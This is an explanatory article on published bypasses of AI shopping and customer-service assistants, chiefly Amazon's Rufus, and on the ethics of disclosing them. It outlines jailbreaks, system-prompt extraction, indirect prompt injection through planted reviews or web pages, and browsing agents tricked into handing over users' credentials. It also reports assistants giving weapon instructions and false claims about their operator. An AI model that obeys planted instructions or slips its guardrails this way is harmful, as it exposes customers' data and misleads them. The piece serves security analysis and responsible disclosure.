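# Publishing bypasses of AI shopping assistants: the cases, the disclosure rules and the ethical dispute

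## What shopping assistants are, how they can be bypassed and who is harmed

An AI shopping assistant is a chatbot or software agent that runs on a large language model and helps customers find, compare or buy products. Its operator, the company that offers it, normally wants it to talk about little besides shopping, and restricts it with instructions, filters and training. These restrictions are its guardrails, and a bypass is any way of getting past them. Security researchers, journalists and ordinary customers have found and published bypasses of several retail assistants, especially Amazon's Rufus, sometimes in enough detail for readers to repeat them. Security professionals disagree about whether publishing bypasses protects the public. Much of the disagreement is about who can be harmed, which depends on how these assistants work.

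### The parts of an assistant

Amazon's Rufus is a good example because Amazon has described it in some detail. Amazon launched a test version in February 2024 for a small group of US customers on its mobile app. By July 2024 every US customer with the app had it, according to Adegbola's *Amazon’s AI shopping assistant Rufus is live for all U.S. customers* (2024). On 13 May 2026 Amazon renamed it Alexa for Shopping. Customers used to open Rufus by clicking an icon, but the renamed assistant answers by default in the search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Modern Retail, in *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*, judged the new version otherwise very similar in practice. It also gave Amazon's own count of 300 million Rufus users in 2025.

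A language model writes the assistant's replies. Amazon first trained its own for Rufus, mainly on its catalogue, customer reviews and the questions and answers that shoppers post under products. Amazon explained in November 2025 that its engineers had looked at off-the-shelf models, but most did poorly on its shopping tests and others were too slow and expensive. As general models improved, Amazon added several, and Rufus came to run on a mix of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and the custom shopping model, with a router that picks among them for each question. When Claude writes the answer, Amazon is the operator and Anthropic is the model developer. Adding general models also gave people a new reason to try to get past the guardrails, because these models can write software or essays, which a narrow shopping model mostly can't.

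The operator steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that is placed before the customer's message and hidden from the customer. The operator can also add filters, which are separate checks on the question or the answer. How Amazon combines these is largely unknown. Dejan's *Rufus*, a consultancy's reconstruction from public material, includes a smaller model that classifies each query before the main model starts to write, but notes that Amazon has not published its prompt format or the details of its guardrails.

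In a step called retrieval, other software fetches material relevant to the question and adds it to the text the model will process before replying. For Rufus, this material includes reviews, catalogue entries, shoppers' questions and answers, and live data from Amazon's store systems, according to Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus*. It can also include web pages and the customer's order history. Amazon has since added an "account memory" that stores details a customer has mentioned, such as their children's ages. One request can therefore combine private facts about a customer with text written by strangers.

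Some assistants can also spend money. Members of Prime, Amazon's subscription programme, can ask Rufus to buy an item once its price falls to a chosen level. The order uses the customer's default card and address, and the customer can cancel it for free within 24 hours. Amazon's Buy for Me feature places orders on other retailers' websites, and Amazon says it has grown from 65,000 products to over half a million. For price-triggered purchases, the language model only creates a record of the request, and conventional software watches the price and places the order. This limits what a misled model could do, although a wrong record would still lead to a wrong purchase.

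These bypasses exploit a weakness that language models share. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that these models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The operator's rules, the customer's question and a stranger's review arrive as one run of text, and nothing in the design guarantees that the model will follow the rules and treat the review only as information. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text typed into a form as if it were a command.

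### Five kinds of finding

Published findings about shopping assistants fall into five kinds.

| Finding | Who attacks | Who bears the harm | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-task use | The customer | The operator, which pays for the computing | The operator |
| Jailbreak | The customer | The operator's reputation; a third party, if the output helps someone to do harm | The model developer, and the operator through its filters |
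| Exposure of the system prompt | The customer | The operator | The operator |
| Indirect prompt injection | A stranger who writes text that the assistant retrieves | The customer | The operator, with help from the model developer |
| Ordinary software flaw | Anyone who finds it | Often the customer, through exposed data or a hijacked account | The operator or its software supplier |

Off-task use means getting the assistant to do harmless work unrelated to shopping, such as homework or programming. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* described customers using Rufus to get free access to Claude. The operator pays for each answer, and enough of them might slow the service for everyone else, but the person asking gets what they wanted and no one's data leaks. It is also unclear what counts as off-task, since Amazon's own examples of good questions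 for Rufus include one about the weather in Rome in April.

In the stricter sense, a jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its makers intended it to refuse. News coverage uses the word more loosely, as the Tom's Hardware headline does for what was mostly off-task use. In a March 2024 post, the programmer Simon Willison objected to a related confusion, arguing that "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" are different things. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model itself, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines its developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). By these definitions, a customer who talks Rufus into doing homework has carried out a prompt injection, because the customer got around a rule set by Amazon,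 which was unrelated to Anthropic's safety training.

The distinction matters because it indicates who has to fix the problem. Amazon can rewrite an instruction that tells its assistant to stick to shopping, but it can't retrain Claude. NIST notes that some attacks transfer from one model to others, so a jailbreak that works on a retailer's chatbot may also work on products the retailer has never heard of. The severity of a bypass depends on whether the output would help anyone do harm more than what they could already find elsewhere would, and much of what people get out of shopping assistants probably wouldn't.

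Exposure of the system prompt embarrasses the operator and shows competitors how the product was built. NIST classes it as a loss of privacy, in this case the operator's. The damage depends on what the prompt contains. Instructions about tone are of little use to anyone, but a password or a description of internal systems would help an attacker carry out a more serious attack. The sensible fix is to keep such information out of the prompt.

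In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a review, web page or message and waits for a shopping assistant to retrieve it while answering a customer's question. If the model treats the text as an instruction, the assistant might promote a bad product, disclose details from the customer's account or, if it has the tools, take an action the customer never asked for. The customer may notice nothing odd. A model developer can train its model to resist planted instructions, but NIST's broader advice is to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the application so that a bad output can do little harm. The operator is responsible for that design. As a small example, when Rufus fills a cart from a customer's past orders, the customer can review the cart before paying.

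Ordinary software flaws are in the application around the model. For example, a server might show one customer's conversations to another, or a web page might run the model's output as code. These would be flaws in any online shop. They are also the easiest of the five to fix permanently, because a programmer can usually find the fault, correct it and test the correction, whereas nobody can check every sentence that a model might receive.

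Much of the dispute over publishing depends on who attacks whom. When customers use an assistant off-task, jailbreak it or expose its system prompt, they target the operator's product. Indirect prompt injection and ordinary software flaws let a stranger harm a customer who has done nothing unusual. NIST's taxonomy similarly separates prompting attacks by whether the attacker is the system's main user or only controls material that the system takes in. Publishing a way to make Rufus write essays gives readers something to use against Amazon, whereas a working injection lets them attack other customers.

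That makes the second kind of publication more dangerous, but it also gives customers a much stronger claim to be told. A customer who knows that planted reviews can steer an assistant can stop letting it buy things, but can do nothing comparable about people using it to write free essays. The distinction is imperfect, because a jailbreak can hurt outsiders if its output is dangerous enough, and a leaked system prompt can help an attacker write a better injection.

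### How software security arrived at coordinated disclosure

Anyone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, and when. Full disclosure means publishing the flaw in enough detail to reproduce it, without waiting for the vendor, the company that could repair it. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the flaw to the vendor privately and publishing after a repair or an agreed period of silence, called an embargo. CERT/CC, which has done the most to define the practice, describes the finder as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

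CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, was founded in 1988 with US government funding, in response to the first major virus outbreak on the internet (O'Reilly, *CERT's Current Process*). It has passed reports between finders and vendors ever since, but vendors had little reason to hurry while a flaw stayed secret. Some stalled and some threatened to sue, and researchers who had been through this turned to full disclosure. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) places that movement in the early 2000s. It probably began a little earlier, because by October 2000 CERT/CC was already answering questions about whether it had adopted full disclosure itself.

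CERT/CC (2000) announced a new policy of publishing every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusually serious or difficult cases. It would not distribute exploits, meaning code or instructions that carry out the attack, because in its experience they benefited few people compared with the number harmed by their malicious use. Paller, research director of a security training institute, told Government Technology that the delay helped attackers, who "don't need 45 days".

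Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the deadline stricter and better known. For over a decade, its researchers had let vendors set the timetable, and Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team now gives vendors 90 days. If a vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, though a vendor with a patch nearly ready can get up to 14 more days. The limit is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

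Project Zero's results look good by its own figures. Of 1,927 flaws between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and the team published the remaining 60 without a patch. But these reports came from Google, and a vendor might not respond as quickly to an unknown researcher. The team also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. When a vendor declines to fix something, Project Zero stops treating it as a security matter and publishes the details. By that logic, an operator that dismisses a report of off-task use as not a security problem would have little ground to complain if the details were published.

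People used to say "responsible disclosure". Happe and Cito explain that the industry moved to "coordinated disclosure" to avoid implying that every other approach was irresponsible. Vendors began to offer bug bounties, programmes that pay for reports of flaws within a stated scope, and by the late 2010s CyberScoop reported that the US Defense Department ran one. Researchers have long faced the threat of lawsuits, so they look for a safe harbour, a promise from a vendor or in law not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.

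These inherited rules only partly suit shopping assistants. Rufus runs on Amazon's servers, so a fix reaches every customer at once and the 30 days for installing patches serve no purpose. But a retailer that builds on another company's language model depends on its supplier in much the same way as other companies that sell products with someone else's components. Willis (2025), announcing a Project Zero trial, described flaws that a component's supplier had fixed while the company selling the finished product had yet to include the fix. Under the trial, the team announces within about a week that a report exists, without technical details, and keeps the 90-day deadline.

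Project Zero's case for publishing unfixed flaws is harder to apply to chatbots. Project Zero argues that publication gives attackers little, because its reports usually cover one link in a longer exploit chain and turning them into a real attack takes substantial further work. But some chatbot bypasses are a few lines of plain language, so a precise description of one may already be a working attack. Describing such a bypass while withholding the exploit, as CERT/CC could with a flaw in 2000, may therefore be impossible.

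## What was published about Amazon's Rufus

Between March 2024 and March 2026, five sets of findings about Amazon's shopping chatbots became public. Some were little more than jokes, while one involved a chemical weapon. In two cases, the finders contacted Amazon before publishing. The other three began with a user's post on X (formerly Twitter), which a news site or a security company then followed up.

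### The first findings, March to July 2024

Shortly before Rufus, Amazon began testing a simpler feature in its mobile app that answered questions about a product, mainly by summarizing its reviews and listing. Maria Boschetti, an Amazon spokesperson, confirmed the test in a January 2024 report carried by NBC Miami. Journalists who tried the feature that month found that it mostly kept to the product. According to The Verge's *Amazon’s new AI chatbot generates answers, jokes, and Jeff Bezos style tips*, it would write a joke or a bedtime story about a product but had no answer when asked for a recipe.

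By March the feature seemed much less restricted. A Twitter user called Cake discovered that it would behave like a general chatbot, and the news site 404 Media tried it. *Amazon's Hidden Chatbot Recommends Nazi Books and Lies About Amazon Working Conditions*, which 404 Media published on 12 March 2024, reported that the feature recommended racist books, gave false information about working conditions at Amazon and wrote a job application letter with invented work experience. Amazon might have changed the feature since January, or the journalists might only have asked different things.

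The application letter is simply off-task use, but the false information about working conditions could have misled a customer who asked about them in good faith. Reporting that a company's chatbot gives wrong answers about the company is ordinary consumer journalism, and there seems to be little reason for a journalist to hold it back until the company has a fix.

It is unclear how much software this feature shared with Rufus, which was then in a limited test. But by July 2024, the chatbot on Amazon's product pages was Rufus. On 9 July, researchers at Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for language models, saw a post by Jay Phelps that showed Rufus answering questions unrelated to products. They ran their own tests and published the results two days later.

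Dror and Lanyado (2024) reported in *Bad Rufus* that, without a jailbreak, the assistant gave them instructions for making an incendiary weapon and suggested shops that sold the materials. They also obtained what they took to be Rufus's system prompt and security instructions, and after that Rufus answered questions it had refused earlier. In another test, Rufus refused in its written reply, but the links underneath led to the products the researchers had asked about. The block on the reply apparently did not apply to the product suggestions. Dror and Lanyado attributed some of this behaviour to the way Amazon had combined retrieval with guardrails.

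Lasso's post includes the questions asked and screenshots of the answers, so readers could try the same thing. It doesn't mention telling Amazon, and no public record of a private report has turned up. If Lasso did tell Amazon, Amazon had two days at most to respond, far less than the 45 days CERT/CC gives vendors or the 90 Project Zero gives.

Lasso could reply that Phelps had already made the problem public. That is a good defence for the off-task use, which his post had already shown, but a weaker one for the weapon instructions and the system prompt, which Lasso's researchers found themselves. According to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Unhelpful AI Shopping Assistant*, Rufus became available to all US customers on 12 July, the day after Lasso's post, so many more people could benefit from the warning or try the questions themselves.

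### The two findings that went to Amazon first

Tenable, a cybersecurity company, reported a jailbreak of Rufus to Amazon's Vulnerability Research Program on 20 August 2024, with detailed steps and screenshots. According to Tenable's *Amazon Rufus AI*, Amazon acknowledged the problem and replied that it had already identified it internally. Tenable published on 25 September, 36 days after its report, when Amazon had still not fixed the flaw. Amazon had updated Rufus during the research, but the bypass kept working and the researchers found new ones.

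Thirty-six days is less time than either CERT/CC's or Project Zero's deadline would have given Amazon, but Tenable held back more than Lasso had. The text of its post describes results without giving steps, though the post includes screenshots. Tenable doesn't say whether Amazon agreed to the publication date or asked for more time.

Rufus gave advice on how teenagers could buy alcohol, information about growing cannabis, and legal defence strategies that Tenable thought a criminal might misuse. It also helped the researchers choose a political party, which is embarrassing for Amazon but not obviously dangerous. Tenable also reported that Rufus had leaked its system prompt and some internal Amazon business policies. Language models can invent plausible documents, and neither Tenable nor Lasso describes checking that the text they extracted was genuine. Amazon acknowledged the jailbreak, but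 that doesn't show the text was genuine, because a real bypass can still produce a partly invented document.

Tenable gave most prominence to a different result, in which its researchers got Rufus to recommend Pepsi over Coca-Cola as the healthier drink. The company argued that someone could bias Rufus towards a brand by tampering with the reviews and product descriptions it retrieves, which would be indirect prompt injection or something close to it. Tenable did not plant false product data to test this, saying that doing so could harm real users and would breach research ethics and Amazon's user agreement.

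This restraint limits the evidence. Researchers who steer their own conversation with Rufus have shown only that they can mislead themselves. To show that a dishonest seller could mislead other shoppers, they would have to put false text where Rufus might retrieve it for those shoppers, which on a live shop would cause the harm they are testing for. The most serious claim in Tenable's post is therefore the one it didn't demonstrate. Amazon is much better placed to run that experiment because it could use a copy of the store that no customer sees.

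The other private report came from 0Din, a programme that Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward people who find flaws in generative AI systems. Its researchers found a way to make Rufus answer requests for dangerous or illegal information that it would normally block. 0Din's *Ødin Secures the Future of AI Shopping* says that Amazon learned of the flaw in September, evidently September 2024, and promptly fixed it on every platform running Rufus. Mozilla's *The 0Din Discovery That Strengthened Amazon’s AI Shopping* also says that Amazon acted swiftly and fixed the flaw worldwide. Neither gives a date for the fix.

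0Din's public record of the case (2025) appeared on 10 February 2025, between 133 and 162 days after Amazon heard about the flaw. That was well beyond Project Zero's deadline and roughly four times as long as Tenable had waited. The record is brief and contains no prompts, but 0Din's blog post sets out the whole bypass step by step, with a worked example. It is the most complete working attack in the series, and 0Din published it after telling Amazon and, by its own account, waiting for the repair. If the repair held, the steps were no longer much use against Rufus, though they could still help someone test another retailer's assistant.

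0Din rated the flaw "Level 3: Significant Risk", which it defines as covering content that is dangerous but not highly restricted, with recreational drugs as an example. The worked example in the blog post concerned a chemical weapon, which most people would rate higher. Perhaps 0Din was rating Rufus's actual answer, which may have fallen well short of usable instructions. Neither the record nor the blog post reproduces that answer, so readers can't judge.

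### The posts of March 2026

Tom's Hardware got the idea of using Rufus as a free Claude from an X post of 6 March 2026, which showed Rufus answering a technical question about robotics. CX Foundation (2026), which writes about customer service, identifies the account as pseudotheos. The post was a tip for other users, and there is no sign that anyone reported the bypass to Amazon first.

Tom's Hardware then tested Rufus and said in its headline that it could be "easily jailbroken", but its own results were much weaker than that. Rufus answered one question, about the differences between two families of computer processor. It began to answer another, about the future of the AI industry, but stopped abruptly. The remaining attempts failed. The article also mentions a Reddit user who found Rufus extremely hard to jailbreak and not worth the effort.

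Even the one success is doubtful. A reader commented under the article that a shopping assistant should answer a question comparing the two processors, since Amazon sells computers with both. When Punto Informatico repeated the test in Italian for *L'assistente AI di Amazon va oltre lo shopping*, Rufus answered the processor question in full and then linked to laptops for sale, but it refused the question about the AI industry. The site thought that "jailbreak" might be too strong a word, and suggested that Amazon may prefer to nudge customers back to shopping.

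The robotics answer is better evidence, because it is hard to imagine what purchase it could have helped with, but it is only one exchange. Tom's Hardware thought Rufus seemed to be learning to resist as the questions went on, but a separate filter that stops some answers midway, or ordinary variation between replies, would look the same from outside. CX Foundation wrote on 24 March that Amazon had not tightened its assistant, unlike the restaurant chain Chipotle after a similar episode. That may be so, but Rufus refused at least some off-topic questions from the journalists who tried it that month.

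| Published | Who found it | Effect | When Amazon was told | Amazon's answer | Repaired? | Working detail printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | A Twitter user, then 404 Media | Off-task answers, racist book recommendations and false information about Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Examples of the results |
| 11 July 2024 | A Twitter user, then Dror and Lanyado of Lasso | Weapon instructions and exposure of the apparent system prompt | No report found | None found | Unclear | The questions, with screenshots |
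| 25 September 2024 | Tenable | A biased product recommendation, restricted content and exposure of the apparent system prompt | 20 August 2024 | It already knew, according to Tenable | Not by the date of publication | Screenshots, but no steps in the text |
| 10 February 2025 | 0Din | Answers to requests for dangerous or illegal information | September 2024 | It made a repair, according to 0Din | Yes, according to 0Din, on an unknown date | Full steps in a blog post |
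| March 2026 | An X user, then Tom's Hardware | A few off-task answers | No report found | None found | Unclear, with mixed results in tests | The user's example and the topics of the later tests |

### Whether Tenable and 0Din can both be right

Tenable reported that Amazon knew about a flaw in Rufus and left it open for at least five weeks, while 0Din reported that Amazon promptly closed a flaw in Rufus after hearing about it. Amazon received the two reports within about six weeks of each other.

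The two accounts are nevertheless compatible, mainly because they describe different bypasses. 0Din had found one gap in Rufus's filters, and Amazon could add a check for that kind of request and test whether it worked. Tenable's report covered a jailbreak with a wide range of effects, and its researchers kept finding new bypasses as Amazon updated the product. If the underlying problem was that users could get Rufus to break its rules in many ways, no single filter would have fixed it. Amazon may have been working on both problems and finished the easier one first.

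The dates are consistent with this too. Tenable's account stops on 25 September 2024, when Amazon may have known about 0Din's finding for a few weeks or not at all. 0Din's account doesn't imply a repair before that day, since "promptly" could mean a week or a couple of months. Amazon's work on 0Din's finding might also have fixed part of what Tenable had reported. According to Mozilla, the new filters caught other bypass methods, and Amazon tightened its internal safety checks. Tenable's post doesn't report a later test, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the work fixed any of Tenable's findings.

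One of the accounts may also be oversimplified, since each publisher benefits from its own version. Tenable's post ends by recommending that businesses install AI detection and response tools, and a flaw that survives several updates helps promote them. 0Din exists to show that rewarding researchers and reporting privately gets flaws fixed, and a quick worldwide repair supports that claim. Mozilla's version adds little independent support because Mozilla founded 0Din. None of this is evidence that either account is false. Tenable's is easier to rely on, though, because it gives the date of its report and makes a limited claim about a particular moment. 0Din gives no date for the repair and doesn't describe retesting the bypass afterwards.

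Amazon's statement that it already knew might show that its own testing was working and that it learned nothing new from Tenable's report, but it might equally show that knowing about a jailbreak wasn't enough to get it fixed. By August, Lasso's post about Rufus's apparent system prompt had been public for over a month, so at least that part of Tenable's report wasn't new. Tenable's account of the reply doesn't include when Amazon discovered the problem or whether it planned to fix it.

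### Amazon's statements, and the successor to Rufus

No direct public reply from Amazon to any of the five sets of findings has turned up. Outsiders know of its reactions through Tenable, 0Din and Mozilla. Amazon's general statements came before the findings. When it launched the Rufus test in February 2024, it warned that the technology "won't always get it exactly right", promised to keep improving it, and asked customers to rate answers with a thumbs up or down and add comments if they wished. The warning covered mistakes but didn't mention deliberate attempts to cause them.

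It is easy to read too much into Amazon's silence. The company may have thanked the finders privately, or judged most of the findings too trivial for a statement. It also knows the finder's position from experience. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic when an Amazon team found a bypass of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. But without a comment from the operator, readers who want to know whether a published bypass still works have to rely on the finder's word or try it themselves.

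Even less evidence is available on Alexa for Shopping, which replaced Rufus in May 2026. No first-hand account of a bypass has turned up so far. The Rufus results may or may not apply to it, but a bypass could expose more about customers. Amazon says conversations and preferences now pass in both directions between its shop and customers' Alexa devices, so the assistant can draw on what people said at home as well as what they bought.

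The lack of published findings about Alexa for Shopping does not show that it is secure, either. By early October 2026 the assistant had been available for about 21 weeks, and 0Din published its finding about Rufus between 19 and 23 weeks after reporting it to Amazon. A researcher who reported a flaw in Alexa for Shopping in its first days and waited as long as 0Din did might only now be preparing to publish.

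## Other retail and consumer assistants: exposed data, hijacked agents and false reports

People who bypassed Rufus's guardrails mostly gained something for themselves. Other disclosures from 2025 and 2026 describe what a stranger could take from a customer, such as a home address, a conversation with support staff or the contents of an inbox. Some of these reports are much easier to check than others, and at least one bypass that spread widely in 2026 was probably fake.

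### Shops and customer service

Yuma, a software company, supplies a chatbot called Chat AI to several online shops. In a 2026 advisory, Tenable warned that anyone could use Chat AI without logging in to find out what other customers had bought and where the shop was sending it. Tenable rated the flaw "High" and listed "No known solution".

That could mean that Yuma never replied, disputed the finding or was still working on a fix. No reply from Yuma has turned up, nor has the date Tenable reported the finding to the company, so it is unclear how much warning Yuma had or whether it has since fixed the chatbot.

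The advisory is only a few lines long, but it names the product and states what a stranger would need to look up an order, which is probably enough to carry out the attack. Tenable didn't name the shops that use Chat AI, and this gives their customers a little protection. But shoppers rarely know who made a shop's chatbot, so most of the people at risk can't tell that the warning is about them. Shop owners can make better use of the advisory, since they know what they have installed and can switch it off.

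Rein Security's researchers found a series of flaws in a major retailer's shopping assistant on 12 March 2026 and told the retailer the next day, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*. Rein says that by combining the flaws, its researchers could run their own code in the system behind the assistant with only an ordinary shopper's access. It published its findings on 16 July, 125 days after telling the retailer, and said the retailer had still not fixed the flaws. Rein withheld the retailer's name "for legal reasons".

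Running code on a company's servers is among the most serious things an attacker can do, and it might give access to customers' records. Rein says it looked at no user data beyond its own test session and changed nothing on the live service. That restraint protected customers, but it also means Rein didn't show that an attacker could reach anyone's data. The code may have run somewhere sensitive, or in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. The retailer could say which, but SecurityInfoWatch reports no reply from it, and other journalists don't know whom to ask.

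The Lenovo case is much better documented. Lena, the customer-service chatbot on Lenovo's website, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found that an attacker could use a single message to Lena to steal support staff's session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. The attacker could then have entered the support system as a member of staff and read customers' open chats, and possibly old ones, according to Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025).

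The researchers found the flaw on 22 July 2025 and reported it the same day, and Lenovo acknowledged it on 6 August, according to Adversa AI, a security company. Cybernews published later in August, after Lenovo had protected its systems. In a statement to Cybernews and SC UK, a security news site, Lenovo thanked the researchers for a disclosure that "allowed us to deploy a solution without putting our customers at risk". The flaw was an ordinary software bug in the website around the model, which probably helps explain why Lenovo could deal with it within weeks.

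After the repair, Cybernews printed most of the message and explained what each part did. It also warned that an attacker might be able to run commands on Lenovo's computers and move deeper into the company's network, but said its own researchers "didn't attempt any of this".

### Assistants that browse and read email

A shop's chatbot can normally expose only data held by the shop and its suppliers, but an assistant that browses the web or reads email can reach anything its user has given it access to, which may include a work account and years of correspondence.

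LayerX, which sells browser security, tested six AI assistants that can read web pages, click and type for the user. Five were built into AI browsers, and the sixth was an add-on that lets Anthropic's Claude operate Chrome. A web page that LayerX had prepared got all six to copy login details from a user's work account and hand them over. LayerX called the technique BioShocking, after a video game. The test took place in a controlled environment, and the file the assistants copied was harmless.

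LayerX reported the problem to Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, on 20 October 2025. Ten days later it told OpenAI and three smaller companies, Fellou, Genspark and Sigmabrowser, and on 26 January 2026 it told Anthropic. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed or ignored the report, and the three smaller companies never answered. SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* repeats LayerX's account of these outcomes and includes no statement from any of the six companies.

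The finding was public by 29 June 2026, when Underhill (2026) covered it in *BioShocking AI*. The vendors therefore had roughly five to eight months, well over the 90 days that Project Zero gives. LayerX then named all six products and showed the attack step by step, although it said five of them still had no working fix. It also advised users to reduce the risk by deciding what the assistant may see and withdrawing its access afterwards.

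CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point discovered in June 2026 that data could pass between two ChatGPT accounts that should have had no connection. They waited until the attack no longer worked before publishing the finding on 8 September. In their demonstration, ChatGPT answered a user's ordinary question while also fetching data from that user's Gmail and passing it to the attacker's account. The user saw nothing unusual. For the attack to work, the victim had to have connected Gmail and then opened or used something the attacker had prepared.

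The connection between accounts was already gone by the time Check Point finished its report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*. OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the internal system involved. It is unclear whether it did so because of Check Point's warning, and no date for the warning has been found. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports Check Point's view that other companies' assistants may have the same design weakness, though Check Point did not demonstrate this.

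The next finding concerned Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting meant to prevent this kind of theft. OpenAI introduced it for business customers in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It switches off or limits features that connect ChatGPT to the web and other services, and *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as intended for "users with higher security needs". Willison (2026) welcomed the design but pointed out that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly stop a determined attacker from extracting data.

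Alexey Bukhteyev, a researcher at Check Point, found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. While the mode was on, an attacker could still collect a user's conversation or show the user a fake login page. In ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop application, an attacker could steal the conversation without the user clicking anything, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*. People who had turned the mode on probably had more private information than most users and were more likely to trust ChatGPT with it.

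OpenAI repaired the flaw on 18 September, and Check Point retested its technique and found that it no longer worked. Check Point published its findings 48 days after the repair, on 5 November according to the Russian news report *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*. OpenAI had made the repair on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, so users had nothing to install in those seven weeks. Check Point may have wanted to check for variants or finish its paper, but the coverage doesn't explain the delay.

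| Assistant | Reported | Repaired | Published | Vendor's answer | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuma's Chat AI | No date found | "No known solution", according to Tenable | 2026 | None found | The names of the shops |
| Unnamed retailer's assistant | 13 March 2026 | Not by publication, according to Rein | 16 July 2026 | None found | The retailer's name |
| Lenovo's Lena | 22 July 2025 | Before publication | August 2025 | Confirmed the flaw and thanked the finders | Publication, until the repair |
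| Five AI browsers and Claude's Chrome add-on | 20 October 2025 to 26 January 2026 | Only OpenAI's, according to LayerX | By 29 June 2026 | One fix, one failed patch, one report closed or ignored, three with no response | Publication, for five to eight months |
| ChatGPT, data passing between accounts | No date found | Before publication | 8 September 2026 | Confirmed that it had retired the system involved | Publication, until the attack had stopped working |
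| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | No date found | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Made a repair | Publication, until 48 days after the repair |

### What finders hold back

Delaying publication protects a product's users while its flaw is open, but by the time the report appears, outsiders may have nothing left to test. Someone who doubts a report about desktop software can often install an old version and try the attack, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can restore the ChatGPT of June 2026. Readers can judge whether Check Point's attacks ever worked only from its demonstrations and from what it and OpenAI say about the repair. Delay also leaves users without a warning, so a person who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT that summer had no particular reason to disconnect it.

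Withholding the company's name prevents other researchers from repeating Rein's test or finding out later whether the retailer fixed the flaws. Shoppers can't avoid the assistant, and the retailer can't deny the report without revealing that it is the company in question. Withholding the name does protect the retailer's reputation, and it may protect Rein from a lawsuit. It also makes the flaws harder to find, though perhaps not by much, because the number of major retailers with an AI shopping assistant is limited and an attacker could try several.

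In all six disclosures, the finders described at least in outline how the attack worked. Withholding the steps, as Tenable did in the text of its post on Rufus, makes a flaw harder to exploit before it is fixed, and it limits readers less than withholding the company's name. Without the steps, readers can't repeat the test, but they know which company to ask, and other researchers know where to look. A finder can also show the steps privately to a third party such as CERT/CC, which can then say publicly whether they work.

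Waiting for a fix before publishing the details, as Cybernews did, avoids much of this trade-off, but it only works if the vendor makes one. If Lenovo had ignored the report, Cybernews would have faced the same choice as Tenable, Rein and LayerX.

### The McDonald's and Chipotle posts

In March 2026 a viral post claimed that Pepper, the customer-service bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, could write software for anyone who asked. Soon after, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram made the same claim about McDonald's and urged people to stop paying for Claude. Fast Company reported that the McDonald's claim reached 1.6 million views, a figure from a summary by Grok, the chatbot on X.

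Both stories were believable, because people really had got unrelated answers out of Rufus. In late 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealership's website had also got its sales bot to agree to sell a $76,000 vehicle for one dollar. But Sally Evans, Chipotle's external communications manager, told the technology publication CIO that someone had faked the post about Pepper in Photoshop, and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code".

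Her denial also casts doubt on some of the later coverage. CX Foundation wrote that Chipotle tightened its bot afterwards, but if the bot couldn't write code, Chipotle had no need to. Chipotle may have changed something anyway, or CX Foundation may have believed the viral post without checking it.

The McDonald's claim is probably false, but this is less certain than in the Chipotle case. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no sign of the exploit and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent. McDonald's did not say this on the record, and it has an interest in saying that its chatbot works properly. The Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, so they count as only one piece of evidence, and a screenshot of a chat is very easy to forge.

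Fast Company's article dates the bypasses of Rufus to between late 2025 and early 2026, but it illustrates them with findings that Lasso and Tenable published in 2024. A reader could easily conclude that Rufus failed in the same ways more recently than anyone has shown.

### Reports from companies that sell protection

Tenable, Rein, LayerX and Check Point all sell security products, so a frightening discovery can bring them customers. Tenable's advisory on Yuma appears on a page with a form for requesting a sales demonstration. According to SecurityInfoWatch, Rein set out to show that a popular kind of protection, which inspects only the messages going into and out of a language model, is inadequate. Rein then recommended tools that watch what the assistant does, which is what it sells. A company that designs a study to support the case for its own product is likely to publish the results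 that support it.

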